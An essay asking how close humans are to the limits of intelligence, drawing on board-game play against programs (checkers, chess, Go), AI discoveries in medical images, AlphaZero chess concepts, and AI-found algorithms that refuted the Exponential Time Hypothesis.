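Brains use a lot of energy, and people draw opposite conclusions from this about how much we can understand. Wolpert argues that natural selection would have given our ancestors no more brainpower than they needed to survive on the African savanna. If a complete science requires abilities that were useless there, we probably lack them. Boudry and colleagues describe a more hopeful view, that brains needing so much energy would not have evolved unless they let us understand the world. But our ancestors only needed to understand the parts of the world that affected their survival, so this argument doesn't show that we can understand quantum physics.

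The long delay before farming already weakens the argument that the first species to build a civilisation is unlikely to be near the top of what is possible. Deutsch thinks the delay happened because early humans could think creatively but their cultures suppressed new ideas for hundreds of thousands of years. In his view, their brains evolved to preserve what their elders knew, not to innovate. If so, the date of the first cities depended on when people became free to use their minds.

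Someone who believes humans are universal learners can also accept that we are near the bottom of that group in intelligence. As one of DragonGod's readers might put it, we could be the stupidest possible universal learners. Smarter minds would then be possible, but given enough time we could learn anything they could.

The writer James Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues that evolution could not have made us any smarter. Clever animals are good at cheating one another, so they can live together peacefully only in small groups, and chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Advanced thought needs far larger groups, in which people can divide up the work and pass on what they learn. Once humans had language and shared ideas, culture could hold thousands of them together. Miles thinks natural selection then had nothing left to act on and stopped making people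 smarter. He expects the same happened on other planets, and concludes that any aliens would have an average IQ of about 100.

Culture does not seem to stop natural selection so completely. After people began keeping dairy animals, genes that let adults digest milk spread through several populations. Even if selection for intelligence did stop, it stopped because people had become clever enough to sustain a culture, not because brains had reached a limit. Some people are far more able than the average, and no law of biology prevents a species whose average member is as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. Miles's theory fits quite well with the view that humans are only just clever enough for civilisation.

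His ceiling also applies only to minds that arise naturally. Engineers can make a machine smarter even if the extra intelligence wouldn't help an animal have more offspring. The machine's size isn't limited by a birth canal, and it can use more than the roughly 20 watts that a human brain runs on. People have already built aircraft that fly faster than sound, which no bird has done. Miles discusses AI separately and worries that systems shaped by competition would lack human compassion, but he gives no reason to think that they would stop at human intelligence.

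## How far from perfect play were the best people in board games?

Strong players of several board games have estimated how much better anyone could play, and we have since used computers to check. The best people played noughts and crosses perfectly and checkers almost perfectly. In chess and Go, they fell far enough short of perfect play that they would now lose almost every even game against a good program. Experts judged the gap correctly in checkers and surprisingly well in Go, but they were too optimistic about human play in chess.

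A perfect player never makes a move that turns a won position into a draw, or a drawn position into a loss. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), two perfect players always draw, and most children soon learn to play that well. A smarter mind could still win more often against beginners, because some safe moves are more likely to confuse them.

### Checkers

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved that two perfect players also draw at checkers. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so they worked forward from the start of the game and backward from the end.

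The researchers' program started at the end of the game, with every position that has a single piece left. Whoever owns that piece wins. The program then worked out the two-piece positions, each of which leads to a one-piece position or repeats. It continued up to ten pieces and stored the results of 39 trillion positions. The researchers' programs also searched forward from the start of the game until each line of play reached a position with a known result. Play reaches these positions fairly quickly because players must capture whenever they can.

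The forward search could skip most positions because, to prove that a player can avoid losing, a program needs to find only one safe move on each of that player's turns, though it must check every reply the opponent could make. The search covered roughly 10^14 positions, a tiny fraction of the total. Even so, the project lasted from 1989 to 2007, including a pause of several years while computers got faster.

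The result is a weak solution, which gives the outcome of perfect play from the start of the game and a way to achieve it. A strong solution, which the researchers thought impractical at the time, would give the outcome from every position that could arise.

Checkers grandmasters had expected for decades that perfect play would lead to a draw, and they knew a lot about how to achieve it. Schaeffer and colleagues used a line of play from human books to guide the early search for their proof. When they compared the proof's main lines with published human analysis, they found only unimportant errors in the human work.

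Marion Tinsley, probably the best checkers player ever, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, which also suggests that people had come close to perfect play. In 1992 he narrowly beat Chinook, the researchers' program, in a world title match. He withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human. Schaeffer said in Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* that nobody alive could ever beat the full program, although someone who played a perfect game could still draw.

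If perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, a player loses only after making a serious mistake. Tinsley's record suggests that he rarely made one, but it can't show exactly how rarely, because most of his opponents were people who could have failed to take advantage of his mistakes.

The best people were close to perfect mainly in the positions they usually played, and knew much less about unusual ones. According to Discover, checkers masters believed for 97 years that White would always win from one particular position, and Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a ten-piece position in which a player can force a win but needs a sequence of 279 moves, counting both sides. A person probably couldn't find that win unaided.

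### Chess

Nobody has solved chess, which has somewhere between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, so we can't measure how far the best people are from perfect play, only how far they are behind the best programs.

Chess players measure such differences on the Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

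1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The highest chess rating any person has reached is Carlsen's 2882, in 2014, and today's top players are rated around 2800. Stockfish, a free program, is rated about 3650 on one of the main computer lists. With a lead of about 800 points, it would be expected to draw about one game in 50 against them and win the rest. This is only a rough guide, because the computer lists are based on games between programs, not games against people.

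In the 1920s, the world champion José Raúl Capablanca thought the best chess players had little room left to improve. He worried that they would soon be able to draw whenever they liked, and proposed a larger board with extra pieces to keep the game interesting. The draws in 25 of the 34 games of his 1927 title match against Alexander Alekhine don't prove him right, because two players may also draw often when they fail to punish each other's mistakes.

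Programs' lead over people is also fairly recent. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, it won two games, lost one and drew three, and it needed 480 custom chips. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an online essay that gives these figures, says that Stockfish on a laptop would now easily beat Carlsen. But it also argues that people are not as hopeless at chess as they are at arithmetic. A cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime, but no chess program can do a person's lifetime of work at the board in a second.

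This is a reasonable way to compare how efficiently people and computers use their time. But it is a poor guide to who wins, because a player who is only slightly worse at each move can still lose every game.

#### Giving away a piece

Handicap matches, in which the program starts with fewer pieces or some other disadvantage, give a better sense of the gap. In 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a different advantage in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Komodo won one game and drew the other three. In 2020 it played a six-game match without one of its knights and lost 5–1 to the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon.

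Programs have since become much better at this. Developers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, another free program, specifically to play with missing pieces. Since 2024 these versions have beaten many grandmasters in fast online games despite starting without a knight. The very best players would probably still be favourites with an extra knight if they had more time to think.

Part of this improvement comes from allowing for human mistakes. A program that assumes perfect play from its opponent has little basis for choosing between moves when it is a knight down, since all of them should lose. A program trained for handicap games can avoid exchanges, keep the position complicated and wait for a mistake. Its results therefore depend on how often people go wrong under pressure as well as on how well it plays.

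#### Have the programs reached a ceiling?

When the top chess programs play each other from the normal starting position, nearly every game is a draw, so organisers of computer tournaments now make them start from openings that favour one side, and have each program play both sides of every opening. The draws suggest that chess, like checkers, is a draw with perfect play, and that even a perfect player would struggle to beat the best programs from the normal starting position.

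If nearly all games end in draws, the Elo scale can hardly register any further improvement. Suppose a program drew 98 out of 100 games against a perfect player and lost the other two. The perfect player would score 51%, a lead of only about 7 Elo points. The program could still be making many small mistakes, as long as few of them were bad enough to lose the game.

Results between very strong players in normal games do seem to have a ceiling, but chess programs can still get better at saving bad positions or at beating people after giving away a piece. Capablanca seems to have been right that near-perfect players would mostly draw, though he was wrong about how close people were to playing that well.

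### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. According to Go Magic's *Chapter 1*, from a book by a Korean amateur, a difference of one rank between amateurs is worth roughly one stone. Extra stones are worth more to strong players, because they know how to use them.

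Go professionals used to gauge how far they were from perfect play by asking how many handicap stones they would need for an even match against the "God of Go", an imaginary perfect player. According to Go Magic, the general view was that a top player would need two. Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the 20th century, gave that answer, and so did Lee Sedol.

Others thought the gap was larger. Bruce Wilcox wrote in a book that most estimates put God, meaning a perfect player, three ranks above the top Go professionals. He added that one professional reportedly wouldn't bet his life on a game against God without a four-stone handicap. BobMyers (2005) tried to improve on this passage in *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, a discussion on a Go website.

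BobMyers assumed that professionals reviewing their games afterwards could find a clearly winning line in half of the games they had lost. A player who found those lines during the game would win 75% of the time against an equal opponent, instead of 50%. He took a one-stone lead to mean winning 67% of games and a two-stone lead to mean winning 83%, so 75% was worth about one and a half stones. He then guessed that a perfect player's lead over professionals was three times as large, or four and a half stones.

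Another participant, who had watched professional analysis on Japanese television for a year and a half, doubted that clear wins turned up nearly so often. He also pointed out that the winner had usually made mistakes too. The factor of three was a guess. Still, the method is sensible because it uses the errors people can detect to estimate how many they make in total.

#### What strong programs showed

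The same professionals badly misjudged the first program that could challenge them. According to Fortune (2016), experts had expected it to be at least a decade before any program beat a professional, until AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in 2015. According to Go Magic, professionals who reviewed those games, including Lee, thought AlphaGo would need at least two stones to play Lee evenly. They believed it was further below him than he was below a perfect player. Lee lost to AlphaGo 4–1 in 2016.

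A later version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost to AlphaGo 3–0 in 2017. Such games could show that the programs were stronger than people, but not by how many handicap stones.

Handicap games in Go measure that distance better. Until mid-2026, the professionals' guess of two stones looked too low. According to Go Magic, top players given two stones could not beat the programs, and with three they won fewer than half their games.

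In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, one of the strongest current programs, with a two-stone handicap in his favor. He lost the first game heavily but won the other two. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, most people in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success. KataGo had won most of its earlier two-stone games against professionals.

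The conditions helped Shin. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that he had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. It would have been stronger with more time.

Shin also planned around the handicap. In the second game he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. 羊城晚报 adds that people who play strong programs do best to avoid fights, because a program that starts one has almost certainly worked out how to continue.

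The scores also show the size of the gap. Two stones are worth about 17 or 18 points, and Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. He therefore gave up about 13 points relative to KataGo's play in the second game and about 6 or 7 in the third. Some of that may have been deliberate, since a player who is ahead can give up a few points for safety. These amounts are small on a board with 361 points, but without the extra stones he would probably have lost both games.

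#### Did the professionals guess well?

The professionals' guesses were all close, compared with the gap of about 24 stones between the lowest and highest traditional amateur ranks in Korea. Two stones is a little low for most professionals, though it may be about right for the best player alive when he has much more time than the program. Three or four stones looks more accurate for top professionals in general.

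However, nobody has played against the God of Go, and KataGo isn't perfect. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo with a trick that another program had discovered. He got KataGo to surround one of his groups of stones while he slowly encircled KataGo's surrounding stones, and KataGo failed to detect the danger. Its developers have since trained it on such positions.

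A perfect player would never fall for such a trick, so people may be further from perfect play than they are from KataGo. But a perfect player might not be the hardest opponent in a handicap game. Uberdude, a strong British amateur, suggested on a Go forum that a program could learn which mistakes professionals typically make and play to provoke them. He guessed that professionals might need a handicap of four stones against a perfect player and six against such a program.

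### Estimating a gap without examples

Go professionals estimated well how much better a player could be, although they could not have named the moves they were missing. So people can sometimes judge how much room there is for improvement without knowing what the improvements would be.

Go players may have had an advantage in estimating how far the best humans were from perfect play. They regularly used handicap stones to measure differences in skill between people, so they had a scale that they could extend a little beyond the best human. They could also review their games to see how often they had missed something. Experts in other subjects could try something similar by checking how often they later found a much better solution to a problem they thought they had solved well.

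I don't put much weight on the professionals' success, though. Only a few of their estimates are well known, and people may have repeated them because they make good stories. Capablanca was also a great expert, and he expected chess to run out of room for better play when there was still plenty left.

The games also show that a small gap in skill can matter a great deal. A Go player who is two or three stones stronger than an opponent will win almost every even game. People could therefore be close to the best possible performance at some task and still consistently lose at it to a slightly better mind.

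We can't learn from board games whether there are tasks that nobody has thought of. Everyone who plays Go knows the rules and what counts as winning, so a stronger program can only be better at something people were already trying to do, even if it uses ideas that players later learn from it. A game also has a best possible result, whereas outside games it is often unclear how much better anyone could do.

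## Have machines shown abilities that nobody had thought to list?

Machines have done a few things that specialists would probably not have listed as possible, such as telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. So experts can overlook a possible task even in their own field. But people have since partly worked out how machines do most of these things, and in the medical cases the machines' success seems to come more from large amounts of data than from greater intelligence.

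### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on about 1.8 million of these photographs from 284,335 patients (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017; journal version 2018). The networks learned to predict facts in the patients' records, such as age, sex and blood pressure, from the photographs alone. The researchers then tested them on 13,025 other patients.

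The network predicted sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97, meaning that if we pick one man and one woman at random, there is a 97% chance that it rates the man's photograph as more likely to be male. Guessing would give 50%. In the larger test group, its age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time.

Poplin and colleagues wrote that nobody had previously thought such facts were present, or measurable, in retinal images. That may be a slight overstatement, because other kinds of eye scan had already suggested small differences between men's and women's retinas. But eye doctors couldn't see any difference in the photographs. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs and asked which was the man's.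 The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, and 31 people with no medical expertise were right 52.0% of the time. Neither score was reliably better than guessing.

The same researchers then investigated what a network was using. They trained a small one, made heat maps of the areas that most affected its answers, and altered photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. This suggested 14 possible differences. Nine seemed real in a set of 100 photographs, and five of those held up in another 400. In men's eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and junctions, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was darker.

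After a lesson of about 15 minutes on these differences, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the non-experts 66.2%. These scores are roughly comparable to an AUC, which also measures how often the man is picked correctly from a pair. The small network had scored 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another, so people had matched its lower score. They beat guessing by only about a third as much as Poplin's network did, though that network was tested on different photographs.

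The rest of that gap is still partly unexplained. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) write that the features behind AI's predictions "remain elusive". Their formula combines 42 measurements of the retina, such as its colour at several points and the angles of its main vessels, and identifies sex correctly in 80.4% of people over 40. They contrast this with 97% for AI, but that figure is Poplin's AUC, which isn't the share of photographs a network gets right. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that another network, with an AUC of 0.93, identified sex correctly in 86.5% of photographs, and in only 78.6% of those from a different source. So the formula may capture more of what the networks use than Yamashita and colleagues suggest.

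Researchers also disagree about some of the cues. *The German National Cohort* measured about 28,000 people and found slightly denser vessels in women, which fits poorly with the finding that men's vessels are more extensive.

People can therefore understand at least part of this method once they are shown it. It is harder to argue that they could never have discovered it. Someone with a ruler and a few hundred photographs could have found some of these differences decades ago, but nobody had a reason to look.

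### Race from X-rays

In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021; journal version Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) found that networks could predict a patient's race from medical scans. Race here means the category patients chose for themselves, which the researchers treat as social rather than biological.

Networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays in three large American collections with an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99. The AUC stayed at 0.96 or above for networks trained on one collection and tested on another. It was somewhat lower for CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks, mostly between 0.8 and 0.96.

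The researchers tested several explanations for how the networks predicted race from X-rays, and none was enough. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of about 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses alone gave at most 0.61. Dimming the brightest parts of the X-rays, to hide differences in bone density, barely changed the networks' performance. When the researchers cut the X-rays into nine squares and trained networks on one square at a time, six of the nine still gave an AUC above 0.8. When they filtered out everything except fine detail, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays, but networks could still predict race from them.

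Banerjee and colleagues say that human experts cannot do this task. That is very plausible, but they list no test of radiologists among their experiments, so the evidence is weaker than it is for the retina.

Later researchers have found some of the cues. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes a study in which a count of how many pixels in an X-ray had each shade of grey was enough to identify race. Shuffling the pixels would not change this count. Another study found that the patient's position during the X-ray contributed a great deal. *RadDiff* (2026) reports on a network trained on 15,000 chest X-rays and concludes that such predictions depend largely on non-biological factors, such as how staff took the image.

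Banerjee and colleagues had doubted that such factors could explain everything, partly because two of their collections came from hospitals that used the same equipment and procedures for all patients. But staff may still X-ray very ill patients in bed and others standing up, and illness and access to care differ between racial groups. If this is most of the explanation, the networks identify race correctly, but mainly from the circumstances in which patients were X-rayed rather than from their bodies.

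It isn't yet clear how far people can understand this method. Each cue found so far is easy to explain. But if the predictions depend on thousands of faint cues added together, a person could understand any one of them and still be unable to do the task by eye.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 is probably the most famous surprise by a machine. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Players normally made this kind of move closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it lets the opponent secure a lot of territory along the side. AlphaGo had learned from human games to predict human moves, and it estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a person would play this one.

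Anyone could have listed the move, since the board had only about 325 empty points, but experts would have crossed it off. It was briefly like the sketch of an air conditioner in the 11th century, a winning option that people would reject even when they saw it.

But experts soon understood move 37, and Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, says that players around the world have since used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies. There is also little reason to think that no human could have found the move. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had likewise given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, so people do sometimes find moves that almost nobody else would play.

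### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) went beyond single surprising moves and searched AlphaZero systematically for chess concepts that people lacked. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network.

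The researchers began with positions in which a stronger and a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves. AlphaZero plans by comparing possible sequences of moves, and at each step the network's internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a set of weights, most of them zero, that gave a higher weighted sum for the states in AlphaZero's preferred sequence than for those in a worse one. They treated each such set as a concept.

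Two filters followed:

- **Teachability.** The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves for a concept and trained it on examples. They kept the concept if this helped with new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They compared AlphaZero's games with human games, and kept a concept only if the patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for it better. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

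Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
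| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen later. Chess players have long known how to provoke a weakness, but they don't usually do it to prepare a queen sacrifice.

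The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues accept that these results are encouraging but limited. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may have just learned to expect strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated but equally strange moves would have helped to test these explanations. But the scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final test and then chose a different one.

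The grandmasters saw no description of the concepts, which the researchers found hard to put into words. They describe one concept as roughly a way of manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and say it isn't obvious what some of the examples have in common. So a player may learn to use an idea that nobody can state.

The study doesn't show whether AlphaZero has ideas that people could never understand, because the researchers kept only the teachable ones. The 97.6% they discarded are not evidence of such ideas either, because many of the original candidates were probably familiar concepts, or patterns that applied to only one position.

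### Greater intelligence, or more data?

Nobody would call the retina network smarter than an ophthalmologist. It can do only a few narrow tasks, and its success depends heavily on how many photographs it has seen. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, compare several networks trained to tell sex from the retina:

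| Training photographs | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| 173,819 | 0.93 |
| 3,306 | 0.73 |
| 2,170 | 0.60 |
| 2,071 | 0.75 |
| 1,746 | 0.71 |

The studies also used different networks and patients, but the two with the most photographs got far better results than the rest. A person who looked at one photograph every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about two and a half working years to see all 1.8 million. No ophthalmologist has tried this with photographs labelled by the patient's sex, so we don't know how well a person could do after that much practice.

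Despite their experience, the ophthalmologists did no better than the non-experts before or after the lesson. The 2023 study compares this with sorting day-old chicks by sex, which professionals took years to master. The hard part was finding a simple distinguishing feature. Once researchers had identified one and explained it, beginners quickly did as well as the professionals.

The X-ray networks may also have something like a different sense. A person can't judge by eye exactly how many pixels have each shade of grey, but a computer can count them instantly. Someone with a computer could use the same cue, just as someone with a microphone and the right software can detect a bat's calls.

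Board games are a better test of thinking, because both players see the same board. Schut and colleagues suggest that a machine's superhuman ability could come from raw computing power, from new ways of reasoning about what people already know, or from knowledge that people lack. AlphaZero had enough computing power to play millions of games against itself, many more than anyone could play in a lifetime. But it also seems to have useful ideas that the best players had missed, and that looks more like an advantage in intelligence than anything in the medical cases. The grandmasters could learn some of these ideas from about a dozen examples, so AlphaZero's advantage seems to have been mostly in finding them.

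### The surprises we don't hear about

Failures rarely become famous the way surprising successes do. Poplin's network is well known for predicting sex, but the same paper contains much weaker results. The network's estimates of body mass index were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for guessing the average for everyone. Its estimates of long-term blood sugar were also only slightly better than guessing the average.

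Other researchers have reported clearer failures. *Deep Learning Discovery of Demographic Biomarkers in Echocardiography* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but could not match the success others had reported in predicting race. Banerjee and colleagues mention an earlier network that could not identify race from knee X-rays.

Some apparent successes are flukes. In the first 100 photographs that Delavari and colleagues examined, men's optic discs looked clearly larger than women's, but the difference almost vanished in the next 400. If the researchers had stopped at the first 100, they would have announced nine discoveries instead of five. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023) warn in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* that machine learning often finds patterns that hold only in the data used to find them.

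Even a real success may have a mundane explanation. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) studied a network that predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the outside of the eye. Its predictions were linked to eye makeup, presumably because women wear more of it and are more often anaemic. The researchers studied only tasks at which networks already did well, with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more. That is sensible for learning how the networks work, but it makes their examples a poor guide to how often networks succeed.

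Despite this selection, the retina case is enough to show that experts sometimes overlook a possible task. The selection matters much more if we want to know how often they do, which we would need to know to estimate the chance that people would miss a real capability gap. Five surprises would suggest that experts overlook a great deal if they came from ten attempts, but that experts are usually right about what is possible if they came from ten thousand.

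There is also a bias in the other direction. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* points out that networks trained on labelled examples can find only what people have defined in advance. Researchers often test for age and sex because nearly every medical record includes them. Balal, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the capability of deep learning models to predict age*, tested for both in 557,468 scans of the front of the eye. If the retina held traces of something that doctors never write down, such as how well a patient slept as a child, no network trained on labelled examples would find them.

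## Was the failure to find faster algorithms a sign that none existed?

Computer scientists have long relied on a precise form of the argument from missing examples. When decades of work produced no faster method for a task, many came to believe that none existed. In 2026 AI systems proved that some of these beliefs were false and others true. The failed searches were evidence, but weaker than many experts had assumed.

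The searches for faster algorithms are a better test of the argument than surprises in medical images. Researchers had defined the tasks long before anyone solved them, and they knew how to recognise success. They also searched for decades, whereas most people who try to name a task beyond human reach give up after a few minutes.

### The 3-SAT problem

Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Bob and Cara to dinner, and the guest list has to meet three conditions:

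- Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Cara comes.
- Ann stays away, or Bob stays away, or Cara comes.
- Ann stays away, or Bob comes, or Cara stays away.

Inviting only Bob meets all three conditions, but inviting Ann and Bob without Cara breaks the second. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions like these, each with three options, and the task is to find out whether any guest list meets them all.

With three guests, there are eight lists to check. Each extra guest doubles the number, so 100 guests give about 10^30 lists, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

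People found much faster methods than checking every list. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks records for open problems, the best known method in August 2026 took roughly 1.307^*n* steps for *n* guests. That is about 400 billion steps for 100 guests. Each extra guest still added about 31% to the time.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such improvements had a limit. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, any method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest problems, where *c* is a fixed number above zero. The record of 1.307^*n* corresponds to a *c* of about 0.39. People might have lowered that to 0.1 or 0.01, but if the hypothesis were true, they could not have brought it arbitrarily close to zero.

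### Why people believed it

The main reason to think that no faster algorithms existed was that nobody had found any. Beame (2024) writes in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, a set of university course notes, that after more than 50 years the best methods for 3-SAT and similar problems "barely improve on brute force". Beame considers it reasonable to conjecture that the problems really are as hard as these methods suggest.

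In about 2024, Bill Gasarch, who shares the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, wrote down his reasons for believing the hypothesis. He published them in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after the hypothesis had been disproved. One reason was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm, which he called "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. His only other reason was his own opinion.

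Gasarch had a better reason for a related belief, that P does not equal NP. P is roughly the set of problems that computers can solve quickly, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the set of problems whose solutions computers can check quickly, such as 3-SAT. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s that a quick method for 3-SAT would give a quick method for every problem in NP. If P equalled NP, people would have missed quick methods for thousands of very different problems. Gasarch found this more convincing than the failed attempts on 3-SAT alone, and wished he had a similar theorem for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

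In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes outsiders who dismissed experts' belief that P≠NP because they thought computer scientists "are just not very smart". This is a ruder version of the usual reply to the argument from missing examples, which is that humans may not be smart enough to find them.

### How the hypothesis fell

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found a faster method for 3-SAT. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the method's running time is about 2 to the power of

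*n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*),

apart from constants and smaller factors. Logarithms here are to base 2, so log *n* is the number of times we must double 1 to reach *n*. The exponent still grows with *n*, but the fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero. It is about 0.66 when *n* is 2^100 and about 0.13 when *n* is 2^10,000. Since it eventually falls below any fixed *c*, the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.

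OpenAI also published a Lean proof for a slightly slower method that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic's AI had independently found a refutation. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input on 16 October, after writing 14 million tokens (pieces of words). Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. This result also has a Lean proof.

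Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within two days of OpenAI's announcement. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced a refutation they described as elementary. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites it.

The new methods are useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's method just checks every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables (what we have been calling guests) and conditions. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no method of Anthropic's type can beat the older ones on problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, which is far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

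This does not make the experts' inference sound. The hypothesis was about problems of any size, and theorists value methods that work only on extremely large problems, so they would gladly have published this method.

Two other beliefs from Gasarch's draft turned out to be false in the same month. One was about 3SUM, the task of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A well-known method takes about *n*^2 steps for *n* numbers, and most experts thought nobody could reduce the exponent. Anthropic reduced it to 1.9992, which saves about 1% of the steps for a million numbers if we ignore constants. The other was about finding the shortest routes between every pair of places on a map. Anthropic reduced the exponent for that problem from 3 to 2.9995 when the distances are whole numbers.

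Researchers have already proposed new limits. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, suggest replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a weaker one, that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. They show that the weaker hypothesis is equivalent to one from 1990, and that many results which relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold in a weaker form. Gasarch suggests that 3SUM might need about *n*^1.5 steps, "at least until AI gives" a faster method.

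These new beliefs depend on the same kind of evidence as the old ones, but that evidence could become much stronger. If systems that found what people had missed for decades search for years and find nothing, their failure will be stronger evidence than another decade of human failure would have been.

### Multiplying large numbers

The multiplication method children learn takes about *n*^2 steps for two *n*-digit numbers, because every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) uses the example 1234 × 5678. Adding up the products for each column gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying the tens from right to left gives 7,006,652.

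The Fourier transform offers a quicker way to get the column totals for very long numbers. It turns a list of values into another list that describes the patterns in the first. For a sound recording, the new list gives the strength of each pitch. If we transform the digits of both numbers, multiply the two new lists entry by entry, and reverse the transform, we get the same column totals. The entry-by-entry step needs only about *n* multiplications, so the speed depends mainly on how quickly we can compute the transform.

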